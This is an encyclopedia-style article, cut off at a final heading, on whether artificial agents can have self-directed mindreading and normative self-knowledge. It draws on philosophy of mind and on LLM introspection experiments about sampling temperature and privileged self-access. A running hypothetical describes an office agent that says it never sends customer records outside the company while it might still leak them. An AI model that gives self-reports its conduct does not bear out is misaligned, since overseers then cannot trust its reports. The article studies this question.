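# Mindreading and normative self-knowledge in artificial agents

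## What are mindreading, self-knowledge and normative self-knowledge?

Mindreading, also called theory of mind, is the attribution of beliefs, intentions and other mental states to someone, usually to explain or predict what that person does. For example, a person might see a colleague patting his pockets at a locked door and conclude that he thinks he has lost his keys. Mindreading is self-directed when one attributes mental states to oneself. Self-knowledge is a true representation of one's own states or dispositions that is suitably connected to them, though philosophers disagree about what connection is required. Normative self-knowledge is knowing which norms bind one and whether one's states and acts meet them, in a way that guides what one then thinks and does.

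These ideas come from the study of human beings, but artificial intelligence researchers have long asked whether a machine could have such capacities. A recent version of the question comes from work on mindshaping, which refers to practices that bring minds into line with shared norms, such as teaching, correction and holding people to what they say. Dorsch (2025), in a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Mindshaping*, names "self-directed mindreading and normative self-knowledge" as capacities that a social robot might develop. Most of the recent experiments use not robots but large language models, which are programs that learn to continue a text from very large amounts of other text. Even if a system had all of these capacities in a functional sense, whether it is conscious would still be an open question.

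### Beliefs, intentions and reports about them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* groups three capacities under mindreading: predicting what people do, attributing mental states to them, and explaining their behaviour by those states. Prediction is possible without the other two. A shopkeeper who has noticed that a customer comes in at eight can expect him at eight tomorrow without having any view about what he wants. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, mindreading in the full sense involves treating other agents as having psychological states that nobody can observe directly. Predicting people well is therefore not enough to show that a machine reads minds.

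The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes believing something as taking it to be the case. In this usage, the word does not imply doubt, and the believer need not be thinking about the matter at the time. Most philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, meaning a stance towards what a sentence expresses (a proposition). Two employees have different attitudes towards the same proposition if one believes that a client will leave and the other hopes so.

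Philosophers disagree about what makes it true that someone has a belief. On representational accounts, the believer has an inner item, perhaps something like a sentence or a map, that stands for the proposition and plays the right role in inference and planning. A robot might, for example, store a line of machine code meaning that water is H2O and retrieve it when someone asks what water consists of. On dispositional accounts, having a belief depends on the pattern of actual and possible behaviour. The encyclopedia's example is Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and follows American football. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, even if we have no idea what goes on in his head. To find out whether a language model has a belief, a representationalist would examine what the model stores and how it uses it, while a dispositionalist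 would examine what it does across many situations.

Behaviour alone is poor evidence for any single belief. Someone who thinks it will rain takes an umbrella only if he also minds getting wet and thinks the umbrella will keep him dry. In a keynote abstract, Zawizki (2026) makes the general point that any finite set of observed behaviour is compatible with infinitely many possible thoughts. For example, a software agent that keeps a file inside the company may be following a rule, or it may have failed to find the recipient's address.

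The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention: intending to do something later, doing one thing with the intention of achieving another, and doing something intentionally. The most important element here is commitment, which the philosopher Michael Bratman stressed and which separates an intention from a desire that is merely the strongest. A clerk may want above all to leave early on Friday and still not have decided to. Once she has decided, she arranges the rest of the day around leaving early.

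Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes. A student is monitoring when she notices that she hasn't understood a page, and exercising control when she rereads it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on language models and finds no agreed definition; some papers use the word for little more than a model revising its answer after feedback. The survey also separates two easily confused measures. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Sensitivity is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A system that attaches 70 per cent confidence to every answer, and gets 70 per cent of them right, has perfect calibration but no sensitivity, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

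Researchers disagree about how metacognition relates to mindreading. In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) argues that people know their own attitudes by turning their mindreading on themselves.

Finally, a self-report is any statement a system makes about itself, whatever produces it and whether or not it is true. A coffee machine that displays "I am ready" has made a self-report, even if a timer triggers the message regardless of the water's temperature.

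### Norms and regularities

A norm is a standard by which conduct or thought counts as correct or incorrect. A regularity is a repeated pattern. If most people in an office eat lunch at half past twelve, someone who eats at two breaks the pattern but does nothing wrong. If the office has a rule that someone must cover the phones until one, the person on duty who leaves at half past twelve is at fault, even if everyone else does the same.

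Norms are easy to confuse with patterns of behaviour because the two so often occur together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), norms typically show up as common patterns of behaviour that social sanctions and pressure hold in place. But unlike a mere pattern, a norm that a person has adopted guides what she does and is the standard by which she judges her own and others' actions. Lewis Kornhauser points out that a rule in the normative sense does not necessarily imply any regularity of behaviour, because people have many other reasons for acting as they do. Norms also apply to thinking. Dorsch (2026) treats self-knowledge as the ability to reflect on and regulate one's beliefs in light of norms such as justification and truth.

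A newcomer to a group has to work out which of its members' habits are rules from what they do and how they react. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, gave language models this problem. Two models formed a small community that discussed difficult exam questions and kept an arbitrary house rule, such as including a certain symbol in every message. A third model joined without knowing the rule. The others replied "No response." if its message broke the rule, but if it complied, it saw their reasoning, which improved its own answers. Remembering earlier rounds was not enough for the newcomer to learn the rule, so the researchers added a separate component to infer the rule or edit messages to fit it.

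In one version, the community also used a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish", though nobody enforced these habits. In one case, the component wrote down a rule that included all three habits along with the enforced requirement. In general, set-ups that followed the real rule better also copied more of the unenforced habits, and explicit penalties for needless copying did not stop this. Components that attended to which messages were refused did somewhat better. Children also imitate pointless actions, but according to Wynn and colleagues, they do so because they take the actions to be norms, and they do it less when copying has a downside or another explanation is available.

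The experimenters chose silly rules so that no model could have been trained on them. The newcomer was a small model, although stronger models could do the inferring for it. The finding is about norms that an agent must pick up from the reactions of others, which is a harder start than having a written instruction.

### The office agent's sentence

One such agent might be a language model that a company has connected to its email, calendar and customer database and instructed never to send customer records outside the company. When an employee asks how it handles personal data, it answers, "I never send customer records outside the company."

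The meaning of the office agent's sentence is clear, but what the agent is doing with it is less clear. Philosophers of language separate the content of an utterance from its force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates the difference with "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. An utterance can also have no force. A man who says in his sleep that he promises to climb the Eiffel Tower has not promised anything. The agent's sentence has at least four readings, and each can go wrong in a different way.

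The agent's statement may be a repetition of the instruction, with "I" added. If so, it is wrong if it misstates the instruction. For example, if the company had made an exception for its outside accountants, "never" would be a mistake. What the agent actually does with records doesn't affect whether the repetition is correct.

It may be a forecast based on how AI assistants usually behave. Training text probably includes a lot about how carefully such assistants handle private data, and a model can apply that description to itself. The forecast is wrong if records go out. Even if none do, it is poorly founded when this agent differs from most assistants, for example because someone has connected it to a mail system that copies every message to a supplier. Anyone who had read the same text could have made the same forecast about any agent, so on this reading the employee learns nothing specific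 to this one.

An agent that reports its own disposition makes a claim about situations that may never arise, just as a glass can be fragile although nobody has dropped it. If an agent says it keeps files confidential but would hand one to anyone who claimed to be an auditor, its report is false even if no such person has written in yet. A single file leaked through a mail server fault hardly refutes the report, since claims about dispositions normally hold only when other things are equal. A report that is true by luck, with nothing linking the disposition to the words, falls short of self-knowledge.

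Or the sentence may be an undertaking, a commitment to which the employee can hold the agent. The agent's actions then have to match the sentence, rather than the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from his wife's list while a detective follows and writes down what he takes. At the till the two lists match word for word. But if both lists had said coffee and the trolley held tea, the detective would have needed to correct his list, and the husband would have needed to go back to the shelf. Forecasts and reports are like the detective's list, and an undertaking is like the shopping list. If the agent has given an undertaking and a record goes out, the fault lies in what the agent did.

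Undertakings can also fail in other ways. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished misfires, where the act is not performed at all, as when someone names a ship without the authority to do so, from abuses, where the act is performed insincerely, as when someone promises to come to lunch without intending to. A promise has to concern something in the future and under the speaker's control, and it expresses an intention. The office agent may have no control over who can reach the mail system, no authority to speak for the company, and no intentions in the required sense. A promise also normally stays in force until the other party releases the speaker, but the agent may start the next morning with no memory of the conversation.

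Three cases pull the readings apart.

| Case | Repetition | Forecast | Report | Undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides to email a customer file to a supplier | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Broken |
| No record leaves, but the agent would have sent one to a false auditor | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Not broken so far |
| The instruction made an exception for accountants, but the agent would refuse them too | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Kept |

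A single utterance can be both a report and an undertaking, as "I don't drink when I'm driving" often is. Normative self-knowledge would require more than a correct sentence, however the sentence is read. The agent would have to know that the instruction binds it and whether its own conduct complies, and this knowledge would have to affect which emails it sends.

### What happens inside a language model

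To tell the readings apart in practice, we have to ask what produced the words. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token of the text so far into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adjusts the vector at every position using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The intermediate vectors are the model's hidden states, or internal activity. From the final vector, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

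How a layer changes the vectors depends on the model's weights, which are the adjustable strengths of the connections between its units. Developers set the weights in training and normally leave them fixed while the model is in use.

An agent is a model of this kind running in a loop with other programs. When the office agent sends an email, the model writes text in an agreed format and another program carries it out. The same procedure therefore produces both the statement "I never send customer records outside the company" and the command that would send them, at different moments and after different preceding text. Nothing in the procedure forces the two to agree. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning is also text, and reading it is not the same as examining the hidden states.

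The company's instruction comes at the start of the text the model processes, where the employee usually can't see it. It affects the model's hidden states but not its weights, so it has no effect on a new conversation if the company deletes it first. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, does change the weights. The company could fine-tune the model on thousands of exchanges in which an assistant refuses to release records, and then remove the instruction. If the agent still says that it never sends them, it can't be repeating an instruction in its input. The company could also fine-tune the model on the sentence "I never send customer records", with no examples of refusing. Only experiments can determine whether training a model on conduct changes what it says about itself, or whether training it on statements about itself changes its conduct.

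Researchers can also read and alter a model's internal activity directly. To read it, they record hidden states while the model processes many texts, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some feature of the text from those states, such as whether a message contains personal data. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers alter the activity and observe what changes. This is called steering. In a common version, they take the average hidden state over texts that involve a concept and subtract the average over texts that do not, which gives a vector v that represents the concept. While the model runs, they replace a hidden state h with h + αv, where the number α sets the strength. If v represents secrecy and the office agent becomes more guarded about its files, the researchers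 have evidence that this direction in the model's activity affects its behavior.

Concept injection uses the same operation to test self-reports. The experimenter adds the vector for a concept and then asks the model whether it notices anything. Because she chose the concept, she can check the model's answer independently. However, the added vector is artificial, and a model might detect it without being able to report on states that arise during its normal processing.

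## What separates self-knowledge from mere self-report?

Suppose an employee asks the office agent where it is about to email a file, and the agent answers, "I believe this address belongs to our accountants." Suppose too that the agent has some state that counts as that belief. The answer is then true, but the agent might give it only because assistants in the training text tend to give answers of this kind. To count as self-knowledge, the answer has to come from the belief in the right way. Philosophers have three main ideas about how this works in people. An inner monitor may detect the belief, the person may work out what she believes by looking at the world, or she may interpret herself as she interprets other people. What a machine would need for self-knowledge depends on which of these ideas is right.

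### An inner monitor

An old view likens self-knowledge to perception. It holds that people have, besides sight and hearing, an inner sense that scans their own minds. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites the philosophers David Armstrong and William Lycan for modern versions of this view.

The philosophers Nichols and Stich proposed an unusually explicit design called the Monitoring Mechanism, which relies on a "belief box". *Knowing Your Own Beliefs* (2020) explains that believing something on this picture is just having a representation with that content in the box. The person treats whatever is in the box as true when she reasons and acts. "Box" refers to this role rather than to a place in the head. If the box contains "the meeting is at three", the mechanism copies that representation, inserts the copy into "I believe that ___", and puts the result back in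 the box. She then has a second belief, about the first. The same mechanism, or a parallel one, does this for desires, intentions and imaginings. In a passage reprinted by MIT OpenCourseWare, Nichols and Stich remark that the mechanism "would be trivial to implement".

A conventional program that stores "address 14 belongs to the accountants" in a table of beliefs needs only a few lines of code to print "I believe that address 14 belongs to the accountants". A language model has no such table. To show that one has a Monitoring Mechanism, researchers would have to find the internal states that play the role of beliefs, and then a process that takes those states as input and produces the self-ascription. Showing that the model can reread its own emails and work out what it must have believed when it wrote them would not be enough, because the mechanism takes the belief itself as input, and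 an email is only an effect of the belief.

Sydney Shoemaker, in lectures from 1994, objected to comparing self-knowledge with perception. Eyes can fail, so if an inner sense detects beliefs, it should be able to fail too. There could then be a "self-blind" person who is rational, has beliefs and understands what a belief is, but can learn about her own only as an outsider would. Shoemaker argued that no such person is possible. She would see that it is absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it is". So whenever she was ready to say that it was raining, she would also be ready to say that she believed it, and nobody could tell her apart from anyone else. The argument depends on her being rational, and a badly built agent could easily store beliefs that it failed to report. Still, the argument suggests that someone can get her own beliefs right without any monitor.

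### Looking at the world instead

In 1982, the philosopher Gareth Evans described how people can tell what they believe. If someone asks me whether I think there will be a third world war, I consider the same things I would consider if asked whether there will be one, rather than searching my mind for an opinion. Philosophers call this the transparency procedure, because one looks through the question about one's mind to a question about the world.

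Alex Byrne proposed a rule for self-knowledge: if p, believe that you believe that p. A person who follows this rule can almost never be wrong about her own belief. To apply it to the fact that a meeting is at three, she must first believe that the meeting is at three, so her conclusion that she believes this is true even if the meeting is at four. The rule still looks like bad reasoning, because the time of a meeting is no evidence about what anybody believes, and using the same rule to work out a colleague's beliefs would often give the wrong answer.

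A person who follows this procedure learns what she believes once she has considered the question, which may not be what she believed a minute earlier. Someone who has never thought about whether 391 is prime can work it out, but she can't conclude that she believed the answer all along. The rule also doesn't carry over directly to desires, since whether I want a holiday doesn't depend on whether I am on one. Byrne proposes other rules for desires.

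A language model could easily follow the rule. When asked whether it believes that an address is external, it can work out whether the address is external and put "I believe" in front of the answer. For the result to be true, the state that produces the answer must also guide what the model does. The office agent might tell an employee that an address is external and then, when writing the next email, attach a customer file as though the address were internal. Its report would then reflect one part of its processing but misdescribe the part that sends the email.

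The sentence "I never send customer records outside the company" is a harder case because it concerns a disposition, which the agent can't confirm by looking at the records. The closest question about the world is whether to send them, and answering it means making up one's mind. Commitment-based accounts of self-knowledge start from this kind of decision.

### Mindreading turned on oneself

Carruthers denies that people have an inner monitor for beliefs, intentions and other attitudes. He compares four models of how people know their own minds and those of others, as when a woman at a party knows that she wants to leave and that her friend does too. Only his model does without introspection of attitudes.

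Nichols and Stich hold that a person has one mechanism for interpreting a friend and a separate one for detecting her own desires. An artificial agent built this way would need a monitor connected to its own states, and it could have one without understanding anyone else.

One view is that a single faculty handles both our own and other people's desires and beliefs, but has two kinds of access to them. The woman learns about her friend by watching her glance at the door, but has direct access to her own attitudes. An agent built this way would use one interpreter for itself and others, with an additional input from its own internal states.

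On the metacognition-first view, a person detects her own desires by introspection and understands a friend by imagining herself in the friend's place and noticing what she would want there. The philosopher Alvin Goldman defends a version of this view. An agent built this way would have to detect its own states before it could read anyone else's, because it would use itself as the model for other people.

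On the mindreading-first model, which is Carruthers's own, the woman knows her own desire by turning on herself the faculty she uses to interpret others. Carruthers allows that people can introspect what they see, hear and picture, including the sentences they say silently to themselves. She can therefore know directly that she is picturing her front door, but she knows that she wants to go home only by interpreting this and other evidence. She does this so fast, and so far outside awareness, that it does not feel like interpretation.

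The models differ in what could go wrong with someone's mind.

| Model | Lose mindreading but still know one's own attitudes? | Lose knowledge of one's own attitudes but still read others? |
|---|---|---|
| Two mechanisms | Yes | Yes |
| One mechanism, two kinds of access | Only if the input about others fails | Only if the input about oneself fails |
| Metacognition first | Yes | No |
| Mindreading first | No | No |

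Some researchers have argued that autism leaves people with metacognition but without mindreading, and that schizophrenia can leave them with mindreading but without metacognition. Either case would be evidence against Carruthers's view, but he disputes both. He thinks that evidence from childhood development can't decide between the models, and that the three introspective models make evolutionary predictions that have not come true. He also gives no weight to the common belief that we know our own thoughts directly, since fast self-interpretation would feel the same.

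Gilbert Ryle proposed an earlier version of this idea in 1949, when he wrote that John Doe finds out about John Doe in the same ways as he finds out about Richard Roe. *The Opacity of Mind*, a review of a later book by Carruthers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that Ryle still allowed a difference in degree. John Doe has more data about himself because he is always present when he acts.

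On this account, an agent needs the concepts of belief and intention, the ability to apply them to others on the basis of behaviour, and information about itself. Inference from its own outputs can be enough. Suppose the office agent searches its sent mail, finds it has refused thirty requests for records from outside the company, and concludes that it intends to keep the records inside. If it has that intention, it knows its own mind in much the way Carruthers thinks people do. By Nichols and Stich's standard, it has merely found out about itself, because it drew its conclusion from the emails and not from the intention. Any reasoning the agent writes out before it answers is further evidence, a little like silent speech, though anyone with access to the log can read it too.

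### What confabulation shows

Carruthers draws much of his evidence from confabulation, in which people give false accounts of themselves that they believe. The best-known studies are in a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. Nobody spontaneously mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the experimenters suggested it.

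In another study, people memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They could remember the word pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand. Nisbett and Wilson also asked outsiders to guess which word pairs would affect which answers. The outsiders' guesses agreed closely with the participants' own, and neither group's guesses matched the actual effects. A forum post, *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson's*, argues that this comparison matters more than the anecdotes because it tests whether people know themselves any better than a stranger does. The post also cautions that the two groups tied only in the sense that neither could do the task.

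Carruthers also discusses patients who have had surgery to separate their brain hemispheres. An experimenter can show the word "walk" to the right hemisphere alone. The patient stands up and explains that he is going to get a Coke, although the word never reached his left hemisphere, which produces speech. He doesn't feel that he is guessing. Carruthers argues that if interpretation can feel like direct knowledge to this patient, everyone may be interpreting themselves in the same way.

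In defence of the inner monitor, Nichols and Stich distinguish detecting a mental state from causal reasoning about it. Their mechanism only detects, so it would correctly tell a shopper that she prefers the stockings on the right, but to explain the preference she has to theorise about herself, and her theory is wrong. The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011) counters that in other studies people ascribe to themselves thoughts they almost certainly never had, and that their mistakes parallel those they make about others. It argues that these findings have forced Nichols, Stich and Goldman to accept that self-knowledge comes from introspection in some cases and self-directed mindreading in others.

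The journal that published Carruthers's article printed 28 commentaries on it, according to the University of Maryland's *Articles on introspection, self-knowledge, and mindreading*. One of them argues that the shopper may have formed the false belief that the right-hand pair of stockings was softest while she was choosing, and then reported that belief accurately. In that case, she would have been wrong about the stockings but right about what she believed.

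The same commentary also argues from how people read others. To say when Louise thinks the Battle of Hastings took place, most of us consult our own belief about the date and assume she shares it. The mindreading system must therefore have access to our beliefs. If it can use them to work out what Louise thinks, it is hard to see why it would have to infer them to tell us what we think ourselves. A second commentary grants that people interpret themselves but doubts that they use the same system to interpret others. There could be two systems, both capable of confabulation, and Carruthers prefers a single system only because it is simpler.

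Because people confabulate, their feeling of having direct access to their own minds is poor evidence that they have it. Confabulation is much weaker evidence that people never have direct access to what they believe, because so many of the cases concern the causes of a choice. *Knowing Your Own Beliefs* recommends the pluralist view that people know their beliefs in more than one way and that how well they know them varies from case to case. This would be a reason to be more suspicious when an artificial agent says "I chose this supplier because of its delivery record" than when it says "I have this supplier's address as Leeds", even when the same agent says both.

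### A light definition for language models

Researchers who study language models usually call self-knowledge "introspection", and philosophers' disagreement about introspection has carried over into their work. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a deliberately undemanding definition. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The process need not be immediate, and the model need not have special access to itself. They say this definition fits accounts on which people introspect by applying their theory of mind to themselves, and they do not assume that the model is conscious.

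The definition still rules out some self-reports. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model produced six lines and then a list of six steps, which included reading the poem aloud several times, though it had no means of doing so. The list also included picking a simple rhyme scheme, which is more credible because the rhyme in the opening lines probably did affect the lines that followed. But the training text contains many descriptions of how people write poems, and Comșa and Shanahan think that by far the most plausible explanation is that the model was imitating them.

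To avoid such imitation, they looked for a property that no human being has, and chose sampling temperature. The probabilities from which the software draws each token come from raw scores, and the temperature T controls how strongly the higher scores dominate. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose that only two tokens are in play after "Elephants are", with a score of 4 for "large" and 2 for "luminous". At a temperature of 1, "large" has a probability of about 88 per cent. At 0.5 this rises to 98 per cent, and at 2 it falls to 73 per cent. Close to zero, the software nearly always picks the top token. High temperatures therefore produce more varied and eccentric text.

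The user or developer sets the temperature for each conversation, so a model can't have learned the current value in training. The model doesn't receive the value as an input either, because the software applies it after the model has computed its scores. The setting can affect the model only through the tokens the software has already picked.

When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it had none, and it sometimes treated the question as one about body temperature. They got better results by asking it to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described this as simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains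 for love, described the imagery as unconventional, and answered "HIGH".

In this example, the temperature affects the style of the sentence, the model reasons about the style, and that reasoning leads to the report. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that this is a minimal but genuine case of introspection. They present it as an illustration and note that the model's judgement was not always right.

They also acknowledge that a second model could receive the whole conversation and continue as though it had written the first part. To reduce this problem, they had Gemini write the sentence and judge it in a single response. This makes it more plausible that one system did both, but it leaves open whether a second model could have judged the sentence just as well.

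### Does the model know its temperature better than an outsider would?

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) base their objection on that possibility in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. If an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up, he can correctly say whether he has a fever. His body temperature caused the reading, and the reading caused his answer. By the light definition this would be introspection, although anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

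He lacks privileged access, meaning a way of learning about one's own states that is unavailable to an outsider, or less reliable for an outsider using the same effort. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example. Song and colleagues make privileged access part of their definition of introspection. They propose that introspection in an AI system is any process that yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses equal or less computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. The process may make mistakes, as long as an outsider using the same amount of computation would make more. Because the definition compares amounts of computation, a system does not qualify merely by running on better hardware.

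Song and colleagues are strict for a practical reason. If a model can learn about itself only in ways equally open to others, asking the model has no advantage over asking an external evaluator.

They tested the temperature case in two studies. In the first, they asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) to write one sentence and then judge whether the temperature was high or low. They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). They ran each of the nine resulting prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 567 runs per model.

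Every model almost always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a crazy sentence and a low one when it asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The subject mattered less, but three of the four models reported "HIGH" more often for the invented creatures than for elephants. The reports were apparently based on how odd the sentence was. This method gave the right answer in Comșa and Shanahan's examples, where temperature was the main cause of the oddness, but it failed when the prompt itself asked for an odd sentence.

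The second study compared models' reports about themselves with other models' judgments. Song and colleagues took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above and gave them to all four models with a description of the prompt, so that each model judged both its own sentences and the others'. If models had privileged access, they should have been most accurate when reporting their own temperature right after writing a sentence. They did no better in that condition than other models judging the same kind of sentence, and accuracy was no higher than chance.

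This is the same kind of tie as in Nisbett and Wilson's study. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes the outside model as able to infer the temperature, but in the second study neither the outside models nor the original ones could do so reliably. The result counts against privileged access, because a model that had it should have beaten chance. It also creates a problem for the light definition, regardless of how outsiders perform, because that definition requires accuracy and the reports were not accurate across this wider range of prompts.

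A model might in principle do better by registering when the software picks a token to which the model had given a low probability. A run of such tokens would be a sign of high temperature. This method would give the model that wrote the text an advantage, because a different model could compare the tokens only with its own predictions. Song and colleagues' results give no indication that the models they tested in June 2025 do this. They leave open that larger or better models might introspect, and they mention that Binder and colleagues found evidence of privileged access in models with extra training.

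Under the strict definition, a model might count as introspecting because it has a shortcut to the value of a single one of its units, which few people would call introspection. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest excluding such low-level states. A harder problem is deciding who counts as the third party. The employee sees only the office agent's answers, while an engineer at the company can read its hidden reasoning and its instructions. The agent may therefore know more about itself than the employee does, but nothing that the engineer couldn't learn as easily. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* stipulates that the third party is another model with equivalent resources for training and use, and with access to the first model's inputs and outputs. *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues, instead defines introspection by the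 source of the knowledge, which must originate in internal states and must not be contained in, or derived from, the training data.

Much of the disagreement comes from people using the word "introspection" for different purposes. If Carruthers is right about human beings, an agent that correctly infers its own states by interpreting its outputs is doing what we do, and it would be odd to demand more from it. But a company deciding whether to ask the agent about itself or pay for separate monitoring needs to know whether the agent has any advantage over an outside observer.

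### Representing a state and merely reacting to it

Singh and colleagues accept that self-knowledge requires privileged access, and add that the report must come from a second-order representation. This is a representation about another representation in the same system, such as "this answer of mine is a guess". They call this condition second-order computation.

The requirement of privileged access is too easy to satisfy on its own, in their view, because everything a language model does depends on its hidden states. When a model classifies a film review as positive, it uses an internal representation of the review's tone, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting on that representation.

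A comparison from programming illustrates the missing element. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. For instance, an ordinary payroll program multiplies hours by a wage, and a reflective version could also report that the wage is a default nobody has confirmed. Language models certainly use their hidden states in the ordinary way, but the question is whether they also describe them.

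Accurate self-reports are not enough to show self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal vector exceeds a certain size. If an experimenter's interventions always make the vector larger, the rule will detect them reliably through a direct causal link, and an outsider who sees only the text could not match it. But nothing in the rule represents the system's state as its own, just as a smoke alarm detects smoke without representing anything about alarms.

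Research on people and animals ran into the same problem. People tend to be more confident when they are right, which may reflect self-monitoring or just the difficulty of the task. A blurred sign, for example, may by itself make a reader less confident and more often wrong. Psychologists therefore looked for situations in which the two explanations predict different behaviour. When experiments suggested that animals monitor their own uncertainty, critics including Carruthers offered explanations that involved no second-order representation. According to Singh and colleagues, progress required both neural and behavioural evidence. They expect the same for language models, and they conclude, partly from their own experiments, that existing evidence is not enough to show that models monitor themselves in this strong sense.

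Singh and colleagues' demand applies to introspection as the inner-monitor tradition understands it. They say that inferential accounts such as Carruthers's are easier to satisfy and that they aren't arguing against those accounts. It is also still hard to say what makes one state about another, beyond the two varying together. As a practical sign, Singh and colleagues look for a self-monitoring process that researchers can separate from the process it monitors, but they don't include this in the definition.

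### Four tests for a self-report

These conditions give four tests, starting with the one that is easiest to carry out.

1. **Accuracy.** Is the report true? The experimenter needs an independent measure of the state and has to vary it, because a model that always answers "LOW" will be right whenever the temperature is low. In Song and colleagues' second study, the temperature reports fail at this point.

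2. **Causal dependence on the state reported.** If the state changed and everything else stayed the same, would the report change with it? The office agent may repeat "I never send customer records outside the company" quite accurately for months. If its behaviour changed after an update and it went on saying the same thing, the report never depended on the behaviour. Dependence doesn't guarantee accuracy either: a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high responds perfectly well to the temperature. The report need not be in words. Ackerman, in *Introspection in LLMs*, proposes testing models as researchers test animals, by having them choose arbitrary actions that depend on the state. A report that is both accurate and causally dependent meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition.

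3. **Advantage over an outsider.** Does the system do better than a third party could at the same computational cost? The answer means little unless the experimenter says what the outsider can see. A tie can also mean different things. If both do well, the outsider can replace the self-report, and if both do badly, neither is of any use. A related question is whether a report is self-specific, that is, whether it fits the system making it better than it fits other systems of the same kind. On Carruthers's account an agent can fail this test and still know its own mind.

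4. **Second-order representation.** Does the system represent the state as a state of its own, or does it only react to it? Singh and colleagues' threshold rule could pass all three of the other tests and fail here. Nichols and Stich's mechanism would pass by design, since "I believe that the meeting is at three" contains a copy of the belief it is about. It is also possible to pass this test without any advantage over an outsider. The agent that searches its sent mail and concludes "I intend to keep these records inside the company" has represented an intention as its own, using emails that its employer could have read just as easily.

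## What makes self-knowledge normative?

All four tests evaluate a self-report as a description, by how well it fits a state and how it came about. But people also use sentences about themselves to take a position. If a colleague says she believes an invoice is correct and then refuses to pay it, we ask her to explain herself and expect her either to pay or to take back what she said, rather than simply noting that she described herself badly. Several philosophers conclude that saying "I believe p" or "I intend to do A" is partly making up one's mind and taking on a commitment. On their view, knowing oneself involves living up to what one says as well as getting it right.

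### Making up one's mind

The philosopher Richard Moran defends the transparency procedure against the charge that it is bad reasoning. He argues that a person who considers whether p is true in order to say whether she believes p is taking the deliberative stance, in which she asks what to believe and looks for reasons for and against p. She could instead look for evidence about her own mind, which Moran calls taking the theoretical stance. She would then study her own behaviour and conclude that she must believe p, much as a biographer might.

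Suppose a manager asks Ana whether she believes a supplier will deliver on time. Ana considers the supplier's record and concludes that it will. She doesn't then have to check whether she believes this, because she came to believe it by drawing the conclusion. For the same reason, the procedure doesn't work for other people's beliefs. If her colleague Ben goes through the same record, his conclusion doesn't settle what Ana believes. The procedure works for Ana only if her beliefs follow her own assessment of the reasons.

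Moran argues that a rational agent has to take this for granted. If Ana treated her belief as just another fact about herself, she could say, "I evidently believe they'll deliver, but I have no view on whether they will." She would then have stopped using the belief to think about deliveries. Intentions work similarly. Someone who asks herself whether she intends to go to a conference usually settles the question by deciding whether to go.

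On this account, people speak with authority about their beliefs because they take responsibility for them, not because they are the best witnesses to them. Strijbos and de Bruin (2015), in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, quote Moran's remark that "it is his business what he thinks about something". They add that Moran doesn't mean people can believe whatever they like. Ana can't decide to believe that a supplier is punctual because it would be convenient. She takes responsibility for her belief by weighing the reasons and endorsing the result.

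### Commitments and the people who keep track of them

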